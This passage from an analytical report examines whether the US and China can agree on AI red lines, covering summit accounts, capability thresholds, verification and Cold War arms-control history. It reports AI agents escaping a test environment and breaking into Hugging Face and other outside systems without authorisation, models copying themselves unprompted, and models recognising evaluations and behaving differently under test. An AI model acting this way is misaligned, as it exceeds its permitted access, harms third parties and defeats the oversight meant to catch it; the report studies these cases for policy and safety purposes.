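At the September summit, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua. The Chinese list does not connect the memorandum to AI, although it could cover a military AI incident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthrough, but that analysts saw value in such working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

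### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported the phrase as "minimum guardrails" and noted that Trump had not defined superintelligence. This was a change of tone from two months earlier, when Trump had expected no guardrails at all.

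China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi wanted the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". As in September, Xinhua presents this as something Xi said. Elsewhere it uses the words "the two sides agreed", but for a plan to improve relations generally, not for anything on AI.

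The third version came from Bessent, who told the American channel CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the interview. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

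| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Shared limits | Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed | No mention of guardrails |
| Human control of AI in general | No agreement reported | Xi said both countries should ensure it |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent said both leaders had agreed to it | No mention |
| Form | Spoken remarks to the press | Published summary of the meeting |

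Bessent may well be right that Xi agreed, despite China's silence, since Chinese diplomats have said at the UN that humans must always make the final decision on military AI. But if the United States later accused China of breaking the agreement, Beijing could reply that it had never published one.

Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions", then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would rule out weapons that both countries already have, such as the automatic guns on their warships that can shoot down an incoming missile without a person approving each shot. The second version would allow these guns, but the two governments would have to agree on which operations are "major".

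"Involved" is also weaker than "control", since it could describe an officer who simply approves whatever an AI system recommends. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

If Beijing confirmed Bessent's second version in writing, that would significantly extend the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to large conventional attacks and perhaps cyberattacks. For now, his version ranks below that statement because only one government has described it.

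It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a session. Trump and Xi could meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the future of their tariff truce is likely to take up much of their time.

### What the security experts proposed

About two weeks before the Washington summit, two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security published more specific ideas. They were Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University. AsiaOne compares their proposals to Cold War nuclear safeguards.

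Sisson wanted only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems, or on its strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country it attacked would struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack. The rule would still allow such attacks if a human ordered them, which makes it easier for military planners to accept.

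Jiang proposed explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and against autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems. The first restates the 2024 agreement, and the second would close one of its gaps. Jiang also wanted protections for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare, as well as a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same term to justify different degrees of autonomy.

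Jiang's last proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The hotline would work only if somebody answered, which is the problem Freeman describes.

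Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by 17 September, and officials have since adopted little that resembles them. The incident channel is similar to Jiang's hotline, but the announcements do not describe it as military, and there is no public evidence that Bessent took the idea from Jiang. The agreement Bessent described in November overlaps with the experts' concern for human control. No published outcome includes the two proposals that would add most to the 2024 statement, the limit on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems and the shared definition of control.

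The two governments may also find it hard to send negotiators with similar expertise. China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in its arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons and missiles. In Washington, the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for AI, and the Treasury secretary has been the most prominent negotiator. The United States could therefore send officials with a trade agenda while China sends arms control specialists.

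### Export controls, distillation and the fear of slowing alone

Chinese officials have objected to American technology restrictions since the Geneva talks, and Washington has kept adding more. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department again tightened its rules on advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few.

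The export controls make it harder to persuade Beijing to accept a red line, because officials there already see calls for restraint as an attempt to hold China back. The controls may also make Washington less interested in a deal, because American officials who expect them to keep China years behind have less reason to accept limits on American companies. But they also give the United States something to trade. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) found that Beijing wanted to prevent new export controls, so it might accept a limit on AI in return for relief. There is no sign that either side has offered this exchange.

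A newer dispute concerns distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This can give the new model some of the stronger one's abilities at a much lower cost. In a memo before the Beijing summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September, three American security agencies made a similar accusation about distillation against six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

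Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict its use by competitors. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. One American official told the agency that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

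The case for red lines depends partly on who is right about how much distillation matters. If the American official is right, Washington could hope to slow China by blocking access to American models, without negotiating. But a slowdown by American companies would then also be less risky than it looks, because Chinese companies would have fewer new abilities to copy, though they could still catch up to where the Americans had stopped. If distillation is only one factor, Chinese companies could overtake an American industry that slowed down alone, so Washington would need Beijing's agreement to slow down safely.

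Distillation also damages trust more directly. Any serious agreement would require the two countries to share some information about their most advanced models, such as test results or details of safeguards. American officials who believe Chinese companies are stealing frontier AI will be reluctant to share even safety information.

Both governments also say openly that they want to win. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Bessent told CNBC that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. On that view, a Chinese model with advanced hacking skills is a reason for the United States to build a better one. A joint red line would require both governments to believe that their countries are safer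 if neither has such a model.

In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed that the dialogue start by finding a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. This might make it easier to discuss the speed of development later, and neither government would have to slow down first. But the published descriptions of the dialogue mention only an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

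Rivals can still reach a narrow agreement. Trump and Xi continued to discuss AI safety three days after the new chip rules, and Bessent insisted that competition had "nothing to do with" keeping humans involved in major military operations. That may be true, since such a rule leaves both countries free to build whatever they like. But a limit on capabilities would apply to the models they are competing to build, and each government would want proof that the other was complying.

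## Can anyone tell whether a red line has been crossed?

Researchers can test AI systems for most of the abilities on the scientists' 2024 Beijing list, but they have no agreed measure of how much ability is too much. One team can therefore announce that a model has crossed a red line while another, using a harder test, finds that it poses no real threat, as has already happened with self-replication. Rival governments would also have to examine each other's best models, which is a further problem. They could monitor computing power more easily, but they would learn how large a model a developer could build and little about what the model can do.

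### From a sentence to a test

The Beijing red line, for example, prohibits AI that "substantially" increases anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Enforcers would first have to make five decisions.

1. Name the harm. "Weapons of mass destruction" is too broad to test, so a regulator might start with an untrained person producing a known pathogen.
2. Choose a capability to measure. Nobody can run the real event as an experiment, but researchers can measure how much a model helps people with harmless work that needs similar skills.
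3. Set a level, such as a score or an improvement over what people manage with the internet alone.
4. Choose a test, including who runs it, how many attempts the model gets and whether the testers may remove its safeguards first.
5. Decide what happens when a model reaches the level. The developer might have to stop training it, withhold it, or add safeguards and test again.

For the fourth decision, Raman and colleagues compare benchmarks with red-team exercises. A benchmark is a standard set of questions that is quick and cheap to run but not very accurate. A red-team exercise, in which experts probe the model over many sessions, is slower but more reliable. The researchers recommend running benchmarks on every model and red-teaming those with worrying scores. They also want thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict, which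 would be especially important for two governments that distrust each other.

Most proposals add a warning level below the red line. Developers test their models at intervals, and a model can improve a lot between tests, so a developer that looked only for the red line might discover that its model had already passed it. For self-replication, Raman and colleagues write that the ability itself can be the red line, but the threshold that triggers action should be several levels before it. The faster models improve and the less accurate the tests are, the wider that gap has to be.

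### A worked example of "substantially"

Suppose that an untrained person succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time with the help of the internet, and 3% of the time with a new AI model. Has the model "substantially" increased that person's ability?

| Way of counting | Without the model | With the model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative increase | 1% | 3% | Three times as likely |
| Absolute increase | 1% | 3% | 2 percentage points |
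| Successes if 100 people try | 1 | 3 | 2 more |
| Successes if 10,000 people try | 100 | 300 | 200 more |
| Successes if the model also raises the number who try from 100 to 1,000 | 1 | 30 | 29 more |

A model that raises people's chance of success from 1% to 3% triples the risk, but so does one that raises it from one in a million to three in a million. The first increase is only two percentage points, and 97 out of 100 people would still fail. But even two more successes might be unacceptable if each could start a pandemic.

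The last row is the hardest to test. The model makes each person three times as likely to succeed, but it produces thirty times as many successes because more people think the task is worth attempting. A laboratory study would miss the increase in attempts, because researchers recruit the volunteers and tell them to try.

Researchers would also struggle to detect the difference between 1% and 3%. By a standard calculation, they would need roughly 770 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding it, while a few dozen per group would be enough to detect a jump from 1% to 26%. If a government set its threshold at a small absolute increase, the rule might therefore be too expensive for anyone to apply.

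### What researchers recommend

Raman and colleagues would treat a model as an intolerable risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it raised an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage of an attack. The same figure applies if testers score the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan. If testers compare novices with experts, the model crosses the threshold when it closes half the gap between them and the absolute increase is at least 10%.

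The model in the invented example would fall far below this threshold. A model that raised the chance of success from 1% to 24% would also fall below it. Small gains at several stages can combine into a large one. Suppose an attack has four independent stages, and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each. The novice would complete all four about 6% of the time. If a model raised each chance to 70%, the novice would complete all four 24% of the time, almost four times as often, yet no stage would have reached the 25-point limit.

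The authors nevertheless meant to be cautious. They define a "substantial" increase as more than a detectable one and deliberately set their limit there, below what they would call "severe". By their account, Anthropic had treated a similar 25-point gain in accuracy as a yellow line and reserved its red line for models that brought non-experts up to expert level. For open models, the authors suggest setting the limit well below expert level, perhaps halfway there.

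Two of their other recommendations would make thresholds stricter than the Seoul pledge requires. They argue that some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards, because users can get around or remove nearly all of them. The pledge lets companies take those safeguards into account. They also warn against comparing a new model only with models already on the market. If each release can be slightly more dangerous than the last, the total risk can keep growing without any single model breaching the limit.

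A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only when it is being tested. For their deception threshold, Raman and colleagues therefore suggested, with low confidence, treating a model as an intolerable risk if it could tell the two apart at least 60% of the time, unless there was strong evidence that it was aligned. Guessing would give 50%. A few months later, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models did clearly better than chance. According to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 also found that some models could distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Developers did not stop building more capable models. Raman and colleagues had also foreseen that a model clever enough to recognise the test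 could defeat it by answering at random.

Numbers like these remain unusual. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues found that developers' thresholds were still largely qualitative. They wrote that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" points to the right danger, but that regulators could not enforce it consistently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also found that American developers' frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), but it lets each company choose its own.

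Jackson and colleagues also distinguish capability from risk. The harm a model's hacking skill causes depends on who uses it and how well the targets defend themselves. They describe recent work that estimates a model's effect on the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage results. Such an estimate would capture the last row of the invented example, which a test of the model alone would miss.

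However, the estimates depend heavily on expert judgement. The baseline, which is how well attackers do without AI, is also disappearing, because researchers can no longer observe it once most attackers use AI. American and Chinese experts could also get different answers from the same method by starting with different assumptions. They would have less to argue about with a capability threshold, although it is a cruder measure.

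### The Shanghai framework

The most developed Chinese system of thresholds comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI. They published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as a model for other developers. It sorts AI systems into three zones. A system in the green zone needs only routine precautions. One that crosses a yellow line, the early warning, needs stronger safeguards and closer oversight. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

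The laboratory tested leading models in seven areas that month: cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that no model had crossed a red line. None had crossed the yellow lines for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. For biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report the following February and added a harder self-replication test that limited the AI systems' resources.

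The laboratory and Concordia AI have since produced version 2.0 of the framework, which covers cyberattack, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. It defines red lines as unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as early-warning indicators. Testers cannot measure an outcome such as a pandemic in a model, so in practice developers have to rely on the yellow lines.

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai adapted the framework for open models. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the red and yellow lines from version 2.0 but recommends acting on lower test scores, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw an open model after releasing it.

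The document leaves out loss of control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes it worse. The omission will surprise anyone who thinks a shutdown rule should cover every copy of a model, though the document says loss of control will be added if the evidence changes. The document is general guidance for developers and doesn't commit Z.ai to withholding any model of its own, so it doesn't replace the safety framework that Z.ai promised in Seoul.

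#### Biology in Shanghai and San Francisco

One of the red lines in the 2025 Shanghai framework is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The nearest equivalent in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the "High" level. A model reaches this level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.

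OpenAI's definition is more precise about who gets the help and what the baseline is, but neither text quantifies the help. Read literally, the Shanghai line is stricter, since almost any model with knowledge of biology lowers some barrier. The laboratory's testers evidently require more than that, since they found no models over the line in 2025.

The consequences of crossing a line differ more than the definitions. Crossing Shanghai's red line can stop a model's development or release. OpenAI can release a model at its High level once it has put adequate safeguards in place. It did so in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High as a precaution. OpenAI requires safeguards during development only at the next level, "Critical", which a model reaches if it can help experts create highly dangerous new threats or can complete the whole process without people. So OpenAI could release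 a model that would cross Shanghai's red line, even if both developers agreed on what the model could do.

The two biology benchmarks the framework prescribes, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, also leave room for disagreement. Both use multiple-choice questions to measure what a model knows, but a high score doesn't prove that a novice using the model would succeed in a laboratory.

### The self-replication dispute

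In December 2024, Xudong Pan, Jiarun Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. They connected each model to software that let it operate a computer, told it to copy itself, and gave it no further help. A trial counted as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end.

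The Qwen system replicated itself in nine of ten trials, and the Llama system in five of ten. The researchers noted that OpenAI and Google had rated their own leading models at the lowest level of risk for self-replication. They concluded that less capable models had already crossed the red line, and called for international cooperation to control the danger.

Sceptics can fairly object that the test was easy. The models' files were already on the computer, unprotected, and the systems didn't have to find or pay for a new machine. The experimenters had also asked for the copies. Meta and Alibaba let anyone download these models, so one more copy did no harm. With only ten trials per model, five successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 19% and 81%.

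The researchers still have a reasonable case under the Beijing wording, which rules out any system "able" to copy itself without human approval and assistance. It does not require the copying to be difficult, secret or harmful. The researchers' instruction to copy could count as approval, but a system that can copy itself when asked can presumably also do so unasked. The experiment therefore supports the claim that two systems crossed the line as written, but it does not show that either could have escaped from a company trying to contain it.

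Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) at Britain's AI Security Institute tested something closer to an escape in *RepliBench*. They divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy on other computers, and keeping it running for a long time. They gave five leading models 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of solving a task within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that they could do many of the parts and were improving quickly. By December 2025, the institute was reporting success rates above 60% for two leading models in simplified tests, but still considered a real attempt unlikely to succeed.

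The Fudan team meanwhile extended its experiment and reported in March 2025 that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves, including one small enough to run on a personal computer. By the Fudan test, AI systems had crossed the red line some time earlier, but by the British test they were still approaching it.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested whether AI systems would copy themselves without being told to. The researchers gave 21 models ordinary jobs in which making copies could be useful, such as handling a surge in demand. Under pressure, more than half copied themselves to a degree the researchers considered unsafe. The test measured behaviour, so a model could pass it and still breach a red line on ability.

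*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines the two approaches. It counts a system as a loss-of-control risk only if the system has a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and a way to evade monitoring. It reports moderate risk scores across 13 leading models, with clear differences between them, and acknowledges that its simulations need to be more realistic. Its definition would accept a capable system with no motive to escape, which the Beijing scientists would have ruled out.

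### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its most advanced models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and was running them in a supposedly closed environment. Agents based on the models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. The agents had apparently attacked Hugging Face to meet the goal of their test, according to FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026).

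On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*). The agents had also got into the systems of other outsiders, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on 27 June a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by the agents. The staff on call, who were left to judge how to respond, decided that the test did not need to stop.

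The agents had crossed the Beijing red line on cyberattacks if they were able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

The word "autonomously" probably fits the attack, even though OpenAI arguably set it in motion by telling the agents to hack and loosening their safeguards. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. No person had decided that they should leave the test environment either, and those two choices turned an exercise into an attack.

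It is less clear whether the harm was "serious." The Peak's *We read the OpenAI-Hugging Face technical report* stated that no customer data was lost. Investigating and repairing the breach must have cost money, but the Beijing scientists did not specify how large a loss counts as serious. If the red line requires actual serious harm, the agents may well not have crossed it.

The word "able" suggests the opposite. The scientists wanted no system to have this ability, whether or not it had used it. Agents that can break into a technology company unprompted could probably cause serious losses to a less well-defended victim. On that reading, OpenAI's models had crossed the line before they attacked anyone.

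The red line on power-seeking depends on the word "unduly", so it might not cover agents that sought access only to finish a test. The case is easier to judge under TC260's criterion of authorisation, because the agents were not authorised to enter the outside systems. The Global Call's example on cyberattacks would not have covered the incident, because it concerns the release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, and OpenAI had not released these agents.

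### AI systems that do AI research

The Beijing list also rules out systems able to improve themselves, or to build others of similar or greater ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance". AI companies now use their models to help develop the next ones. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that when researchers gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time when writing the code that serves models to users.

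OpenAI's researchers had approved this work, at least in the sense that they had assigned it, so whether it crossed the line depends on whether people also provided "assistance". The agents completed individual tasks unaided, but people still chose the tasks, dealt with the failures and fitted the results together. An agent that fails more than half of its half-day assignments can't yet build its own successor alone. In the ordinary sense of the words, OpenAI had not crossed the line in October.

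But the wording gives no way to tell when it will. If the share of unaided tasks rose to 70% and then 95%, people would be assisting less each time, but no particular figure would clearly mark the end of their assistance. A usable threshold might instead be based on how long AI systems could carry on a research programme without a person making a decision, or on how much they speed it up. Raman and colleagues proposed a threshold of the second type, which AI would cross by accelerating machine-learning research by "y%", but they left the value of y for others to set.

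A rival government would also have trouble getting the figures. OpenAI chose to publish its estimates, which rest on its own records of its staff's work.

### How could rivals check on each other?

Verifying an AI agreement would probably mean combining several methods, each of which reveals something that governments or companies would prefer to keep secret.

| Method | What it could show | What it would reveal | What it could miss |
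|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Which large models a country is training, and their reported test results | The size and timing of projects | Anything a government hides or misreports |
| Monitoring of chips and data centres | Where large amounts of computing power are, and perhaps how developers use them | National computing capacity, possibly including military work | What a model can do, and dangerous work that needs little computing power |
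| Inspection | Whether records, safeguards and equipment match the declarations | Research methods, security weaknesses and possibly the models themselves | Secret sites and changes made after the visit |
| Shared evaluations | Whether a particular model has a forbidden ability | The model's strengths, and sometimes dangerous test material | Undisclosed models and hidden abilities |

Computing power is the easiest of these to monitor because training a frontier model takes a great deal of electricity and many thousands of specialised chips, which come from few manufacturers. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model to have systemic risk. It would place runs above 10²² operations under supervision, and countries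 would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identified six largely independent ways to check how countries use such chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower protection. A country would have to defeat all six to cheat safely. But the paper also found that some of the technology did not exist yet or needed much more testing, and that the monitoring itself would need limits to prevent abuse.

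A stronger system would let countries enforce the limit as well as check it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke describes proposals under which the signatories would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt another's work by withholding its key. Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to accept this soon. Finke assumes they would have no such system and would keep an agreement mainly to protect their reputations.

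A limit on computing power also becomes less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the amount needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer at the limit could train a model as good as one that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start. Distillation, in which a model is trained on the outputs of a stronger one, weakens the limit further. Finke accepts that such a limit would slow AI development without stopping it.

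Inspectors could learn more about a model's behaviour by reading the developer's records, interviewing its staff and watching its tests. But an inspector who can examine a model closely may also be able to steal it, and Washington already accuses Chinese companies of stealing American AI. Engineers might solve part of this problem by building a sealed machine that runs an agreed test and reports only whether the model passed. Each government would then have to trust that the other had not tampered with the machine, and that the model inside was the one the developer used.

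Inspectors could also miss changes made between visits. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a developer could build one between annual inspections. Changing a model takes far less time. A developer could show inspectors a safe version and retrain it the same week.

Shared evaluations would be easier to start with, because the two countries could exchange methods without exchanging models. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues considered research on verification and shared safety protocols among the more suitable subjects for technical cooperation between rivals. Evaluations of dangerous abilities are more sensitive, because a good test of biological weapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge, and a rival would learn from a good hacking test which attacks to expect.

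Independent testing of a Chinese frontier model is already possible. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to evaluate its model for the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, its fee did not depend on the result, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. American officials might still want their own evaluators, but they do not always need Beijing's permission. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded several DeepSeek models and tested them itself. Chinese officials can't do the same with the leading American models, whose weights are secret. A treaty based on mutual testing would therefore require more of American companies than of Chinese ones, unless Chinese developers also had to open their closed models.

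Even with full access, an inspector would find it harder to check a red line on a model's abilities than a limit on computing power. Finding too many chips proves a violation, and a complete count of a country's chips that falls within the limit proves compliance. A test can prove that a model has an ability by getting the model to use it, but a failed test doesn't prove that the ability is missing. The testers may have prompted the model badly or given it too few tools, or the model may have hidden what it could do. It could also gain the ability later through extra training or better software. The scientists in Beijing wanted developers to demonstrate that their models would never cross a red line, and no existing test can do that.

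Finke describes the same trade-off in choosing conditions for lifting an AI limit. Conditions that everyone can check tend to measure the risk poorly, while the accurate ones are open to dispute. Finke would put accuracy first, but less fearful and less trusting governments would probably prefer something they could count.

Governments could combine the two approaches by using computing power to decide which models need attention and testing only those for dangerous abilities. That would help most with a new model that a company was about to release. It would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, which began during OpenAI's own safety test, on its own computers, with unreleased models. A foreign monitor counting chips would have seen nothing unusual. The evidence was in OpenAI's internal alerts, which the Chinese government could read about only after OpenAI published its report.

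## Does agreement among scientists lead to agreement among governments?

Agreement among scientists can help governments reach a deal, but the Cold War record suggests that it rarely produces one by itself. Scientists at the Pugwash conferences, which began bringing together experts from both sides in 1957, probably contributed to the nuclear treaties of 1963 and 1972, but political leaders also had their own reasons for signing them. Some of the Chinese scientists who support AI red lines advise their government, and official texts contain some of the same ideas. But nobody appears to have shown that either the Chinese or the American government adopted a limit on AI because the scientists proposed it.

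### How experts can influence governments

Unofficial dialogues can prepare a deal before governments are ready to negotiate. Experts can agree on what terms mean, as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams tried to do with their AI glossaries. They can carry messages when officials are not meeting. Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, discussed AI risks with Xi Jinping in 2023, as Siddiqui and colleagues note, before the two governments had held any talks on the subject. Experts can also develop tests and draft wording in advance, leaving negotiators less to settle.

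The best-known account of how agreement among scientists can lead to agreement among governments is by the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject. Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts with a recognised claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal.

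Such a community gains influence when leaders face a technical problem and are unsure what their country's interests are. They ask experts, who explain the likely consequences of each choice. The leaders may then adopt new goals and persuade other governments to share them. If the experts also get posts in ministries and international organisations, their influence can last.

The scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) fit much of this description. They share a policy goal and broadly agree on what could cause a catastrophe. They agree less on standards of evidence, since AI researchers still disagree about which test shows that a model can copy itself. That may not matter much, because Adler (1992) found in *The emergence of cooperation* that the American experts who developed nuclear arms control were several factions united mainly against common rivals.

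Politics is the bigger problem. Haas accepted that the distribution of power between countries strongly limits what experts can achieve. A study in the same journal issue, on postwar economic policy, found that experts could agree only on subjects removed from political conflict. Frontier AI, by contrast, is at the centre of the rivalry between the United States and China.

The research may also make experts look more influential than they are. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most studies had looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Researchers who study one case at a time are likely to pick cases in which experts seem to have mattered.

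### The test ban of 1963

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes a series of invitation-only meetings whose organisers wanted scientists to attend as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) work in much the same way.

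The Pugwash scientists worked on one of the main obstacles to a nuclear test ban. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake from a distance, so Washington wanted inspections on Soviet territory, but Moscow resisted them. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed "black boxes", sealed instruments that would monitor tremors without inspectors. British Pugwash (2025) says the meeting and the discussions that followed influenced the 1963 test ban treaty.

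However, the treaty did not settle the problem the black boxes were meant to solve. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev indicated in December 1962 that he might accept two or three inspections a year, but talks deadlocked over inspection within weeks. In May 1963, 34 American senators proposed a partial ban. The scientists may have made a ban look more achievable, but the governments reached agreement by excluding underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

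*From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, gives public protest most of the credit for the treaty. People feared radioactive fallout, and in 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling predicted that the tests already conducted would cause a million early deaths. President Eisenhower told his weapons scientists that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and anti-nuclear campaigner, later travelled between Kennedy and Khrushchev and helped write the speech that opened the way to talks.

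Cousins's role supports the idea that unofficial messengers can help, but he was not a scientist. Pauling was a scientist, but his warning worked largely by alarming the public. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel told a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. According to Wittner, public pressure faded after the tests moved underground, and the arms race continued.

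### The missile-defence treaty of 1972

There is better evidence that scientists influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, later reduced to one, so neither could protect its whole territory from nuclear attack.

American scientists developed the counterintuitive argument for banning missile defences and took it to their Soviet colleagues. If one country could shoot down incoming missiles, its rival would build more missiles to overwhelm the defences. In a crisis, each side would also have a reason to attack first, because its defences would then face only the missiles that had survived its attack.

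The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has used Soviet archives to trace what happened next. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022), by a researcher who writes as Rani, re-examines the evidence. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964, but more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with Americans. Soviet scientists had personal and institutional links to the country's leaders. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist and a military official disagreed about missile defence, and their disagreement caught the leaders' attention.

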